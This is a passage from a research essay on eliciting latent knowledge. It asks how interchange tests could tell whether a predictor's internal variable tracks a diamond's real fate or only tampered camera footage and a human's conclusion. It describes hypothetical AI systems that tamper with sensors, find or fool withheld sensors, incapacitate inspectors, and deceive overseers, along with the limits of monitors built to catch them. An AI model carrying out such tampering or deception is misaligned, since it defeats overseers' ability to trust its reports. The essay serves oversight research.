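O* can be a natural variable for a predictor to compute. If a thief replaces the diamond with glass of the same shape and weight, the pedestal still holds something that looks and weighs like a diamond, and this fact explains both the camera image and the scale reading. A predictor that only has to forecast the camera and the scale doesn't need to compute what the object is made of.

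The network might instead store the two forecasts side by side. A swap that carries over both would then also pass as D, but this case is easier to detect. The tester can search within the swapped directions for a part that changes only the camera forecast, much as Geiger and colleagues found the identity of a single word inside an apparent record of entailment. But if one variable for "looks and weighs like a diamond" determines both forecasts, no such part exists.

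An X-ray detector could tell the glass from the diamond. If the predictor also has to forecast the detector's reading, swaps can rule out "looks and weighs like a diamond" but not "looks, weighs and absorbs X-rays like a diamond". The same is true of each further sensor. With n sensors, there are 2ⁿ − 1 observation variables (seven for three sensors), one for each sensor or combination of sensors. Swapping a variable that covers only some of the sensors leaves at least one reading unchanged, while swapping D changes them all. Ordinary inputs can therefore rule out every observation variable except the one that covers all n sensors.

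This makes a mistake less dangerous in one respect, because fooling every sensor is harder than fooling one. But a safety check on the remaining variable blocks a plan only if at least one sensor would fail to indicate a diamond afterward. The overseer could identify those plans from the predicted sensor values, without looking inside the network.

The Alignment Research Center describes a similar pattern for reporters. One proposal was to hold back a sensor, so that the predictor never has to forecast it but the human sees its reading before labelling the data. The worry is that training would then produce a better human simulator. A commenter wrote it as

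H₁′(A, S₁) = H₂(A, S₁, P(A, S₁))

Here A is the action sequence, S₁ is the reading of the known sensor and P predicts the reading of the hidden one. H₂ gives the conclusion of a human who sees both readings. H₁′ needs only the original inputs, so withholding the second reading doesn't rule it out. The commenter thought a system was unlikely to account for specific new sensors if all its training data predated their installation. The Alignment Research Center was concerned that an AI might need little computation to notice the sensors or infer their locations from people's past actions.

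Even a variable for what every possible sensor would show may differ from D. The same post describes a hypothetical army of tiny machines that take apart the objects in a room and replace them with fakes. If someone broke a fake egg, the machines could imitate the sound of the shell cracking and quickly make a yolk. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe two worlds that look identical on camera, one where the diamond is safe and one where someone has stolen it and hacked the camera. These correspond to (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the toy model. Comparing them requires an input with tampering, which ordinary recordings don't contain.

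### Darkness, a turned camera and a closed box

The picture can differ from the room without any deception. When the lights go out, the camera stops showing the diamond although it is still there, and anyone can check by switching the lights on again. The toy model left out such cases by assuming that the camera always has a clear view. To include them, let V be 1 if the view is clear:

O = (D and V) or T

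If T = 0 and V = 0, then O is 0 whether or not the diamond is there. These inputs are not ordinary in the sense used so far, but a human can still label them correctly. They include cases where D = 1 and O = 0, a combination that earlier required a swap.

A dark frame alone doesn't help the tester, because it looks the same with or without the diamond. The network must also forecast a later frame in which the lights are back on. Suppose the base is a two-frame recording in which the diamond stays, with the lights off in the first frame and on in the second. Its forecast is (0, 1), meaning no diamond in the first picture and a diamond in the second. The tester swaps in the value of D or O at the time of the first frame:

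| Source | Forecast after swapping D | Forecast after swapping O |
|---|---|---|
| The lights are off in frame 1, and a thief has already taken the diamond | (0, 0) | (0, 1) |
| The lights are on throughout, and the diamond stays | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

When the theft is the source, swapping D changes it from 1 to 0, so the diamond should be missing when the lights return. Swapping O changes nothing, because O is 0 in both dark frames. When the well-lit recording is the source, swapping D changes nothing, because D is the same in both recordings, but swapping O should make the diamond visible in the dark. In all three recordings, a human can tell from the second frame where the diamond was.

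The theft also helps rule out another variable, "where the camera last saw the diamond". If the camera saw the diamond before the lights went out and nothing happens in the dark, this variable has the same value as D. To rule it out, the tester needs recordings in which the diamond disappears while the camera can't see it, and the actions or earlier footage must give the predictor enough information to infer that it is gone.

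Each harmless separation still leaves some observation variable that agrees with D:

| What happens | How a human checks | What it rules out | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| The lights go off | Switch them on again | The camera shows a diamond now | The camera would show a diamond if the lights were on |
| The camera turns away | Turn it back | The camera would show a diamond if the lights were on | A camera in the old position would show a diamond |
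| A box closes over the diamond | Open the box | A camera in the old position would show a diamond | The camera will show a diamond once the box is open |

A later frame thus works like an extra sensor. Swapping "what the camera will show once the box is open" changes the later frame just as swapping D does. The two variables have the same value as long as nobody tampers with that frame.

These tests also need a predictor that keeps track of things it can't see, and video models often fail to do this. In *Out of Sight, Out of Mind?*, Ma, Liufu and Gkioxari (2026) gave video generators 225 tasks involving processes such as pouring water or a burning match. They interrupted the view by inserting an obstacle, turning off the lights or turning the camera away, then checked whether the process had continued while out of view. For Veo 3 and Sora 2 Pro, they report that the process continued in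 17.4 per cent of cases, compared with 84.6 per cent when it stayed in view. In one example, an air mattress stopped deflating when the lights went out. These results come from the finished videos, so they don't show whether the model stopped tracking the process internally or failed to use what it had computed.

*Tracking Is Not Permanence* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) tested V-JEPA 2, a model that predicts an internal representation of the missing part of a video instead of its pixels. Xie and Alanwar made pairs of clips that differed only inside a hidden region, where a ball was either still present or gone, and checked which clip the model's prediction resembled more. In one version of the model, the prediction was closer to the "present" clip in 92 per cent of scenes when a moving ball first disappeared from view, but in none of them 0.27 seconds later, although a weak trace of the ball remained.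 The same version did better with a stationary ball. After the first half second, its prediction was closer to the "present" clip in 41 per cent of scenes on average.

Further training can correct this failure in this type of model. After 3,000 more training steps on artificial scenes with containers, the model predicted that a ball was still in its closed box in 100 per cent of scenes, up from 5 per cent. But if a predictor stops tracking the diamond in the dark, no location inside it will pass the test for D, however well the tester searches.

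### Why the human's conclusion passes every harmless test

H has the same value as D in all these examples. A human who watches the whole recording sees the diamond when the lights return and concludes that it was there in the dark. If the pedestal is empty after a theft, the human concludes that the diamond was already gone in the dark. The relabelling proof therefore works with H in place of O.

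Choosing the harmless recordings more carefully would not change this. The tester can use a harmless recording because a human can work out where the diamond was. On any input where a human gets this right, H equals D by definition.

The tests can rule out the conclusions of people who know less. Someone who has seen only the dark frame may not realise that a thief has taken the diamond, so their conclusion can differ from D. Adding the later frame to the test rules out that person's conclusion, but not the conclusion of someone who has watched to the end.

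Christiano and colleagues extend the same idea in discussing training data for reporters. They imagine a trusted operator who tampers with the vault in ways that other people might miss, then labels the results. Suppose people could think of a hundred software vulnerabilities in the camera. The operator exploits number 9, while an observer checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90. The operator's labels rule out a reporter that imitates this observer, but not one that imitates an observer who checks all hundred.

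AI assistants could also teach people new facts, so that they recognise more kinds of tampering. These people's labels would rule out a reporter that imitates someone without this knowledge, but not one that imitates the best-informed person the assistants could produce. That person's conclusion differs from D only when the tampering relies on something even they don't understand.

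## Which tampered inputs separate the variables, and what must a human know to score them?

Recordings with tampering can separate D from O through the camera forecast alone, without a second sensor. Suppose a tester takes a value from a source s and puts it into a base b. If the location holds D, the network combines the source's diamond with the base's tampering:

Y = D(s) or T(b)

If the location holds O, the base has no further influence, and the network repeats the source's forecast:

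Y = O(s) = D(s) or T(s)

Both formulas give 1 whenever the source contains a diamond. If it doesn't, the first gives T(b) and the second gives T(s). The two hypotheses therefore predict different forecasts only when the source has no diamond and exactly one of the two recordings involves tampering. Only four of the 16 ordered pairs of inputs meet this condition, so if the tester used every pair once, a location that holds O would score 75 per cent when tested for D. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods that locate variables inside networks, treats the choice of source as largely defining the task and fixes each example's source in advance.

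### Two tests

In Test 1, a thief has taken the diamond in both recordings. The base recording has false footage that hides the theft, while the source recording shows an empty pedestal. Swapping D leaves it at 0, and the base's tampering still sets O to 1, so the network should still forecast a diamond. Swapping O changes it from 1 to 0, so the network should forecast an empty pedestal even though the feed is false.

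In Test 2, the source is the hidden theft and the base is an ordinary recording in which the diamond stays. Swapping in the source's D sets D to 0. Because the base's camera hasn't been tampered with, the forecast should then show no diamond. Swapping in the source's O sets O to 1, and the forecast should still show the diamond.

| | Base (D, T) | Source (D, T) | Y before the swap | Y if the location is D | Y if the location is O | What the tester must know |
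|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | (0, 1) | (0, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 | Someone has tampered with the base's camera, and the ordinary source has no diamond |
| Test 2 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | The diamond is gone from the tampered source |

In Test 1, the expected result for D is no change, so a location with no effect on the output also passes as D. The tester should first confirm that the swap can remove the diamond from the picture, using an ordinary theft as the source and an ordinary recording of the diamond as the base. In Test 2, the expected result for D is a change, and a location with no effect looks like O.

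If the location does hold D, neither test puts the toy model into an impossible state. Test 1 leaves the base as it was, and Test 2 produces D = 0 with T = 0, which is an ordinary theft. This is an advantage over the two-sensor swaps on ordinary inputs, which had to create combinations that no ordinary input produces. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many intervention methods push a network into states it doesn't reach on its own, which can activate hidden pathways and give misleading confirmation. Test 2 could still do this to a real network, whose activations carry far more than D, T and O.

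### What each label costs

A human can score Test 1 without knowing what happened to the diamond in the base, because D predicts a diamond and O predicts an empty pedestal whether the base is (0, 1) or (1, 1). The source is an ordinary recording, so its picture shows whether the diamond is there. The tampering doesn't have to fool anyone, so a photograph hung in front of the lens is enough.

Scoring Test 2 requires knowing whether the diamond was still there in the tampered case. If it was, the source was (1, 1), and both hypotheses predict a diamond. A tester who wrongly believed it had been stolen would then reject a location that really holds D. For the plans that worry an overseer most, it may be impossible to verify whether the diamond is still there.

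If the swap makes the diamond vanish, the tester can conclude without the label that the location is not passing on O, because the predictor's own forecast for the source shows a diamond (O(s) = 1). The tester needs the label only to interpret the result if the diamond stays, and to show that the value follows the diamond and not something else.

Test 1 checks the output side of the variable and Test 2 checks the input side. A small network shows how far apart these can be. Suppose it computes

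X = D or T

Y = X or T

The second "or T" is redundant, and the network forecasts the camera correctly on all four inputs. X has the same value as O on every input. It still passes Test 1 as D, because the base's tampering enters again after the swap and keeps the diamond in the picture. It fails Test 2, because X is 1 during a hidden theft. An overseer who reads a location on a suspect plan relies on the input side, because they need to know what value the location takes when someone has tampered. If they trusted X because it passed Test 1, they would read a 1 on every hidden theft.

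The reverse problem does not arise as long as the location holds a single quantity with two values. If the location passes Test 2, a hidden theft leaves the same value there as an ordinary theft does. Test 1 then replaces that value with an equal one, so the forecast does not change. Test 1 therefore adds little for a location that has already passed Test 2. It is still useful because it takes little effort to run and uses labels that anyone can check to reject the plainest case of O, in which Y copies the location.

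Neither test uses (1, 1) as a source. This leaves room for another variable, "the diamond is there and the camera is genuine", or D and not T. A network could compute this first and then add the tampering:

Y = (D and not T) or T

Its forecasts are again correct on all four inputs, and the location passes both tests. To check whether the location holds D or "D and not T", the tester can copy its value from (1, 1) into an ordinary theft. If it holds D, a diamond should appear in the forecast, and if it holds "D and not T", the pedestal should stay empty. This test requires somebody to know that the diamond survived the tampering in (1, 1). An overseer who wants to know where the diamond is needs this third test, but one who wants to block every plan that touches the camera can skip it, for the reason Roger and colleagues gave when they left the corresponding programs out of their validation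 set.

### Reading a suspect plan without a label

The informative outcome of Test 2 suggests a way to use a location without labelling anything. The overseer runs the predictor on a suspect plan and records the value at the location. The overseer then runs the predictor on an ordinary recording in which the diamond stays, and inserts the recorded value at the same location. If the forecast now shows an empty pedestal, the overseer can treat that as an alarm. The value is not the same as O, because O = 1 for every plan the planner proposes.

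If the forecast still shows a diamond, the result is ambiguous. The diamond may be safe, the location may hold O, or the swap may have carried over nothing that the later layers use. The overseer can detect a swap without effect by using a second base, an ordinary theft:

| What the swap carries over | Forecast in the recording where the diamond stays | Forecast in the ordinary theft |
|---|---|---|
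| The value 1 | Diamond | Diamond |
| The value 0 | Empty pedestal | Empty pedestal |
| Nothing that affects the forecast | Diamond | Empty pedestal |

Testing a second base input cannot show whether a 1 means "the diamond is there" or "the camera will show it". It also doesn't help if the predictor never worked out where the diamond is. *Is ELK enough?*, a forum post, considers a plan that feeds every sensor the data it would have recorded if nothing had been done. Some reasonable predictor designs would then answer "yes" to whether the diamond is in the vault, wherever it really is, and even a direct translator would pass on that answer. The absence of an alarm is therefore much weaker evidence than an alarm.

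An alarm can also be false. The location may hold "D and not T" and so respond to harmless tampering that leaves the diamond in place, or the foreign value may have disrupted the later layers. These errors are less serious than a missed theft if the overseer can tolerate rejecting a good plan.

The method assumes that the network encodes the value the same way in both contexts. If h(D, T) stands for the activations at the location, then h(0, 1) must have the same effect in an ordinary base as h(0, 0), and h(1, 1) the same effect as h(1, 0). Ordinary inputs cannot confirm this, because a network might store whether the diamond is present along one direction in normal operation and along another, or with the sign reversed, when the camera feed is false.

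Something similar happens in language models. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a direction in Gemma 3's activations that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day". Within a few turns, the non-factual answers scored higher on the "factual" direction than the factual ones. The researchers suspected that the direction had tracked which answer the model treated as the right behaviour, which is normally the factual one.

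To rule this out, Lampinen and colleagues added opposite-day examples to the data used to find the direction. The new direction still worked on such prompts, and scores for general science questions also stayed stable in longer conversations. But in a conversation about the model's consciousness, and in a role play in which it described itself as a god, the scores for answers to questions about the conversation's topic still reversed. The experiment reads a direction without swapping values between runs, so it is indirect evidence about the vault. It does show that a reading validated in one context, even against one deliberate confusion, can reverse in another, and that the reversal can be limited to questions about that context's topic. An overseer can check the encoding under obvious tampering, where people know the diamond's fate, but has to extrapolate to tampering that nobody recognises.

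Swapping in the other direction relies on fewer assumptions. The overseer takes the value from an ordinary theft and puts it into the suspect plan. If the location holds D and the camera is working, the diamond should disappear from the forecast. If the diamond stays, the picture doesn't depend on it, and someone has tampered. The next table gives the result of both swaps for every plan the planner might propose. The outward swap moves the suspect plan's value into a recording where the diamond stays, and the inward swap moves the ordinary theft's value into the plan.

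| Suspect plan (D, T) | Location holds D: outward | Location holds D: inward | Location holds O: outward | Location holds O: inward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | Diamond | Empty pedestal | Diamond | Empty pedestal |
| (0, 1) | Empty pedestal | Diamond | Diamond | Empty pedestal |
| (1, 1) | Diamond | Diamond | Diamond | Empty pedestal |

The inward swap never uses the value that the location takes under tampering, so it relies on the output side, which Test 1 can check with little effort. It works even for the network with the redundant "or T", whose location would mislead anyone who read it directly. However, it detects tampering rather than theft, and only tampering that acts after the location. If a thief leaves a glass copy on the pedestal and the location holds "something that looks like a diamond is there", removing that value empties the picture, so the plan seems sound.

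### Published relatives of the outward swap

The closest published method is *Patchscopes* (2024), which takes a hidden representation from one run of a language model and patches it into another run, with a prompt designed to elicit a description of that content in words. The researcher chooses the target prompt, the position in it, the model, the layer, and any function applied to the representation before patching. The outward swap is a case of this method in which the target prompt is an ordinary recording, the model and layer stay the same, and the output is a picture.

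Moving the representation out of its original prompt ensures that nothing else from that prompt can influence the answer. In the vault, anything the forecast reveals about the suspect plan must therefore have come through the location. But the rest of the target run can add information that wasn't in the representation, such as the diamond already present in the base, which the second base is meant to detect.

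*Activation Oracles* (2025) fine-tunes language models on varied data to answer free-form questions about activations, and treats Patchscopes as the untrained version of the same method. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses such an oracle to test whether a model believes it is in evaluation or in deployment. The researchers give the oracle an activation from one of three depths in the model and ask which of the two the model believes. They ask with the options in both orders, because the oracle may be biased towards whichever comes last.

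A model trained to read activations introduces its own errors. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) found that descriptions of activations may often reflect the reading model's knowledge of the world more than the target model's. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) concerns fine-tuned oracles with blind spots for particular concepts, and distinguishes the information an activation represents from the information the oracle can express. In the vault, the predictor reads its own value, so no second model's knowledge can affect the reading. The predictor could still have a blind spot, which would look like a plan without an alarm.

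### Separating the diamond from what a human would conclude

The human-conclusion variable H needs a different treatment from O, because the camera forecast cannot simply copy it. When a photograph hangs in front of the lens, a human concludes that the diamond is gone while the camera shows it. A predictor could still contain H as an intermediate step and add the tampering afterwards:

Y = H or T

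This gives the correct forecast whether the tampering is obvious or hidden. A location that holds H then passes Test 1 as if it held D, whatever the tampering, because T enters after the swap. It also passes Test 2 if the tampering in the source is obvious, because a human who sees through the trick reaches the right conclusion, so H equals D. It would still pass with more examples of obvious tampering.

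The source for Test 2 must therefore contain tampering that fools the human, and the label must come from somewhere other than that human. The deceived human believes that the diamond is there and expects it to stay in the forecast, so under their label a location that holds H would pass and one that holds D would fail, which is the wrong way round.

How much a label can rule out depends on who can give it. The table shows the expected forecast after copying each variable's value from a theft into an ordinary recording where the diamond stays.

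| How the thief deceives the camera | D | Observer's conclusion | Best-informed person's conclusion | O | Who can label it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A photograph in front of the lens | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Any viewer |
| A software attack that the observer doesn't think of | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The person who staged it |
| An attack that uses physics no human knows | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | Nobody |

How likely a predictor is to contain H is debatable. Christiano and colleagues worry about reporters trained on human labels, whose training rewards good imitation of the labeller. A predictor trained only on footage gains nothing from modelling an overseer's opinion, unless that opinion affects what the camera shows, for instance because a guard reacts to it. So in an untouched predictor, O is more likely than H to be mistaken for the model's belief about the world. But using human labels to search for a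 location in the predictor brings the problem back, because a flexible search might combine several features into one that fits the labels.

### Staged tampering

Such labels can come from a trusted operator who tampers with the camera, as Christiano and colleagues imagine. The operator has an advantage over an equally intelligent observer because the operator starts from the intended effect. For example, an operator can write and encrypt a text in moments, while an observer who sees only the encrypted version might need an impossibly long time to recover it. Staging the tampering also lets the tester decide whether the diamond stays, so it can supply both (0, 1) and (1, 1), and therefore all the sources needed so far.

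Staged examples still cannot rule out the observer who checks all hundred vulnerabilities. Suppose the operator exploits a software flaw and the predictor correctly forecasts a clean picture. The predictor must have taken the flaw into account, so a reporter that reasons with human concepts and has the same computing power can also find the flaw and answer correctly. If the reporter misses the flaw, the predictor has missed it too, and a direct translator would also be wrong. Christiano and colleagues conclude that the direct translator has no advantage on any staged example.

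The difference would appear with an attack that relies on something humans don't understand. One example is an attack that uses an unknown fact about transistors to corrupt a computer's memory under conditions that look innocuous. A human operator could carry out such an attack only by accident, and would be as surprised by the result as anyone watching.

One could try to bridge this gap with a series of better and better judges. The Alignment Research Center discusses proposals to train a model on the judgements H(1), H(2) and so on up to H(N), in the hope that it extends the series to the truth. It worries that the model may learn H(M) for some M greater than N, a judge better than any in the training data but still open to deception. If every judgement comes with its number, the model may learn how the data were generated and behave badly for numbers that never occurred. *Evaluation-Conditioned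 Training* (2026) develops a related idea, conditioning language models on varying oversight quality in training so that they can act in deployment as if under an ideal evaluator. For interchange tests, a series of judges has the same limit as a series of sensors, because H(M) agrees with D on every source that anyone has labelled.

A tester can learn slightly more from a series of thefts than from a single one. The Alignment Research Center's account of one prize-winning proposal describes a robber who puts a screen showing a false picture in front of the camera, first in 1 second, then in 0.5, then in 0.25. By the tenth attempt, the screen goes up between two frames and leaves no trace in the video. The proposal would penalise a reporter for changing its answer a lot when the world has changed only a little, as a human simulator does at the tenth theft. A tester can use all ten thefts as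 sources for Test 2. A location that holds D should empty the pedestal every time, while a location that holds a viewer's conclusion should do so only for the first nine. The tester labels the tenth theft by its similarity to the other nine.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* gives a reason why such series may not exist for the most dangerous plans. Some covert tampering may be so brittle that any small change to the actions would prevent it. In an extreme case, the AI first installs a device that cuts its own power unless the AI's next 50,000 actions match a code fixed in advance. That plan has no slightly clumsier version for a person to recognise.

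### Withheld sensors

A label can also come from an instrument that the tampering has not reached. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that answers questions about the weather using reports from one station, whose anemometer jams and always shows "no wind". A second station supplies the true wind speed. In the vault, a hidden scale could show that the pedestal is empty while the camera shows a diamond. The scale's reading is enough to label the source for Test 2, provided that the tampering has not made the scale wrong too.

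The Alignment Research Center objects that a capable AI may find any sensor and tamper with it. Asking the predictor what a sensor would have shown, had someone installed it, has the same problem, because the AI might have tampered with that sensor too, making the false reading the correct prediction. Later experiments can also mislead, because more thorough tampering can take longer to expose. Suppose tampering that takes 10N + 100 steps requires N steps to expose. A crude attempt of 200 steps then takes 10 steps to expose, while a thorough one of 1,100 steps takes 100. The worse state therefore looks safer to anyone who searches for short experiments that reveal a problem. Sending a person into the vault only adds another sensor. Christiano and colleagues point out that the AI might incapacitate the inspector and write the report itself.

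*Some Hacky ELK Ideas*, another forum post, replies that the sensors should be withheld from the planner, not from the predictor. The predictor learns to forecast all the readings, but the planner's score depends on only some of them. The planner has no reason to fake the others, and won't if faking them takes resources it could use for its goal. A mismatch between the predicted readings that affect the score and those that don't reveals the tampering.

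The post and its comments also describe limits to this reply. A thief, unlike the planner, may want to fool the overseer and so has a reason to attack every sensor. The planner may also fool a withheld sensor by accident. A screen placed far from two neighbouring cameras fools both, and if only a few cameras in a large grid are withheld, the easiest way to fool the rest may be a counterfeit diamond, which would fool the withheld ones too. A commenter therefore recommends withholding a whole type of measurement. Developers who keep adjusting the system until the mismatches stop are also selecting for tampering that the withheld sensors miss. The post's author accepted that the method is good for roughly one use, although another commenter argued that the evidence would weaken gradually.

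The same caution applies to a tester who keeps revising the search for D until its results agree with a hidden scale. But the Alignment Research Center's objection applies less to tests than to sensors used as a permanent defence. A tester needs correct labels only for a limited set of staged recordings, made with weak systems or human operators, so the sensors only have to withstand the tampering in those recordings. The Center also claims only that its failure cases are possible, not likely. But good sensors cannot supply labels for tampering that only a much stronger system could devise.

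Some checks reveal tampering without revealing whether the diamond is still there. If the real diamond has a tiny flaw that a thief doesn't know about, and the flaw disappears from the picture, the footage is false. But the diamond may still be there. Such a check is all Test 1 requires for the base, but it doesn't help with Test 2.

### Simulation

In a simulated vault, the program records where the diamond is, so every combination of D and T has a label, even when no viewer could notice the tampering. Roger and colleagues' measurement-tampering datasets provide such labels on a small scale.

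The Alignment Research Center doubts that anyone can build a wide enough range of realistic simulations. A predictor trained only in simulation would perform worse than one trained on the real world. If developers train on both, a reporter might translate directly in the simulation but imitate a human in the real world. Machine learning could produce better simulators, but a learned simulator stores its world in activations that people cannot read, so someone would first have to elicit the diamond's location from the simulator.

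Testing requires less from a simulation than training does, because the predictor can still learn from the real world and the simulation has to supply only some labelled sources. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes a comparable practice with language models, in which researchers implant a known secret and see which methods recover it. The paper also points out that earlier results are weaker because the models were not built to resist the methods. A test that uses a simulated thief who isn't trying to defeat it has the same weakness.

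The tester must also show that the predictor encodes simulated and real diamonds the same way. An interchange test can check part of this. The tester takes the encoded value from a simulated theft without tampering and inserts it while the predictor processes a real recording in which the diamond stays. If the forecast then shows an empty pedestal, the encoding carries over for ordinary inputs. Checking this for hidden tampering would require real recordings of hidden tampering in which the diamond's fate is known, but the simulation was supposed to make such recordings unnecessary.

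## Do trained networks keep the world and the observer's view apart?

The tests described so far can identify D only if the predictor contains it. A program can give good answers without computing the fact behind them, as the Fermat test for primes illustrated. Two theorems prove that an agent which performs well in enough situations must have learned a model of its environment, but both allow for a predictor that never computes where the diamond is during a hidden theft. We therefore also need evidence from trained networks.

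### An agent that copes with every change

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) considers an agent that observes some variables, makes one decision and receives a utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. For the vault's predictor, the decision is the forecast and the utility is its accuracy. Local interventions then change the environment, and the agent has to keep doing well without retraining. A local intervention applies a fixed rule to one variable whatever the values of the others, such as setting it to a constant, adding 5 to it or turning every "yes" into "no". In a mixture of interventions, chance decides which one takes place.

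Their first theorem is about an agent that makes the best possible decision under every mixture of local interventions. In almost all environments, the agent's decisions determine the causal graph of the variables that influence the utility, together with their probabilities. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as a variable that affects the spread of the utility but not its average.

The proof uses the points at which the agent's best decision changes. Suppose the predictor sees no footage and has to forecast whichever is more likely, a diamond or an empty pedestal. Let q be the probability that the camera shows a diamond, with q above 1/2. Now let someone force an empty picture with probability p. The probability of a diamond on camera falls to (1 − p)q, so the best forecast changes when

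(1 − p)q = 1/2

If the forecast changes at p = 0.375, q must be 0.8. (If q is below 1/2, we can force a picture of a diamond instead.) We can recover the rule O = D or T from the forecasts alone by fixing D and T at chosen values and repeating the procedure.

A second theorem allows imperfect decisions. If the agent's expected utility is always within δ of the best possible, its decisions determine an approximate model, which may omit weak causal links. When δ is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to δ.

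The theorems also require that the decision not affect the utility by changing the environment. This holds for a forecaster but not for a planner, though Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to planners. The best decision must also depend on how the environment behaves. Finally, the theorems assume that the agent knows which change has taken place. This doesn't weaken the result, because an agent that copes without this information could ignore it.

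These conditions cover sensor failure. A camera stuck on a picture of a diamond is a local intervention that sets O to 1, and Richens and Everitt also include changes that remove one of the agent's inputs. In Friedl and colleagues' weather example, a robust agent that knows the anemometer has jammed stops repeating its reading and bases its answer on how windy it usually is or on the other measurements.

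But the weather agent's utility depends on the real wind, which a second station measures. The vault's predictor is scored against the footage, so a stuck camera makes the predictor's task easier: it only has to forecast the same stuck picture.

The theorem also concerns what the agent's decisions reveal across all the interventions together. The agent need not compute every variable on every input. Take a predictor that works as follows:

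1. Work out whether someone has tampered with the camera.
2. If so, forecast a diamond and stop.
3. If not, work out whether the diamond is there and forecast accordingly.

This predictor is right on all four inputs of the toy model, so its forecasts are optimal however often each input occurs. An experimenter who controls D and T could recover the full mechanism, "O = D or T", from its behaviour. But on a hidden theft, the one case where an overseer needs the predictor to apply that mechanism to the diamond, it stops at step 2, and no variable inside it has the value D = 0.

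Finally, the theorem assumes that the agent is already robust. Richens and Everitt point out that an agent cannot learn a causal model that its training data does not identify. Ordinary recordings do not determine what the camera shows when T = 1, so a predictor trained only on them is not guaranteed to be as robust as the theorem requires.

### An agent that can reach many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals in one environment. The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, every state is reachable from every other, and the probabilities of moving between states stay the same over time. The agent always sees the full state. A goal is either a sequence of up to n subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such sequences.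 The agent has failure rate δ if, for each of these goals, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

Let P be the probability that a given action leads from one state to another. From the agent's choices alone, one can compute an estimate P̂ whose error is at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.5, n = 101 and δ = 0.5, the error is at most 0.1. So an agent that can pursue sequences of 101 subgoals must have learned this probability to within 0.1, even if its chance of success is only half the best possible.

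Richens and colleagues obtain the estimates by giving the agent goals that it can achieve in either of two incompatible ways. A capable agent tends to choose the way that is more likely to succeed, so each choice gives information about the probabilities. They tried a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. These agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guarantees nothing about them, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n. No such procedure can work for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues construct an agent of this kind that is optimal for every immediate goal and whose choices are compatible with any value of P.

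This theorem doesn't cover sensor failure, because it assumes that the agent sees the full state. Such an agent sees the diamond itself rather than a picture that someone could falsify. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables if it saw only part of the state. A later paper, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the claim to agents with such a partial view. Even so, if an agent's goals in the vault all concern what the camera shows, it can achieve them without keeping track of a diamond that no longer affects the camera.

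Even an agent that sees everything can miss part of the causal structure. Richens and colleagues note that when X causes Y within the same state, an agent can plan optimally for every goal without knowing which causes the other. An agent that knows only that the diamond and its picture appear and disappear together could therefore still satisfy the 2025 theorem. Under the 2024 theorem, however, an agent that adapts to changes in its environment must know which causes the other.

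Both results recover a model from an agent's decisions, not from its activations. Richens and colleagues stress that they prove only that a world model exists in the policy, not that the agent uses it to plan. Their procedure recovers the environment's actual behaviour, which may differ from the model the agent itself uses. But an interchange test needs a specific location in the activations whose value represents what happens to the diamond on the given input.

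### A predictor that stops too early

Christiano and colleagues describe a case in which the predictor works out the diamond's fate too late for one of their proposals to work. The proposal was to favour the direct translator over the human simulator by penalising a reporter for reading late parts of the predictor's computation. The predictor computes the predicted footage last. If it works through events in order, it works out that a theft has happened before it works out whether the footage will reveal it. For example, a robber may hide a theft behind a fake screen that later rips. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has worked out the theft, while the human simulator has to wait until the predictor has worked out the rip.

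A more careful robber reverses this order. He first changes the camera so that it will always show the diamond, then steals the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once he has changed the camera, what a human will believe is certain, while the diamond's fate is still uncertain. A reporter that gains by answering early can then report that the diamond is safe without waiting for the outcome. The Alignment Research Center used the same pattern against several proposals in its prize competition. In some of them, the reporter could choose which of the predictor's activations to read, and determining what a human will believe sometimes requires fewer activations than determining what is true.

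The reporter takes the shortcut in these examples, but the predictor could too. Christiano and colleagues remark that there is no reason for a predictor to compute anything more once it has predicted the video. If the tampering is permanent and complete, nothing that happens to the diamond afterwards can change the video, so the predictor does not have to model the theft.

Kim (2026), in *Latent State Design for World Models under Sufficiency Constraints*, gives a general reason why prediction alone doesn't prevent this. Kim distinguishes an internal state sufficient for predicting observations from one sufficient for making decisions. The first can discard differences that affect the value of an outcome but not what anyone will observe. If the camera feed is permanently false, (0, 1) and (1, 1) lead to the same footage forever, so a predictor can merge them without losing accuracy, even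 though the difference matters greatly to the diamond's owner. An exact belief state, which assigns a probability to every possible state of the world given everything observed so far, would keep the two separate. Kim treats it as an ideal that some world models approximate.

A neural network with a fixed number of layers runs all its units on every input, so it saves nothing by skipping D. It may well compute D during a hidden theft because the same units do so in ordinary recordings. However, training would not correct these units if they were wrong. Let D′ be a variable that equals D when T = 0 and takes arbitrary values when T = 1. A network that computes

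Y = D′ or T

forecasts the camera perfectly. D′ passes every test on ordinary inputs, and it passes Test 1, in which the source is an ordinary theft. Whether it passes Test 2 depends on the value that D′ happens to take during a hidden theft.

Training does correct D′ if some other part of the forecast depends on the diamond, such as a second sensor's reading or the camera's view of the room after a false feed ends. A tester who stages short or partial tampering may therefore find a D that works well in those tests, even though the same location is unreliable when tampering is permanent and complete.

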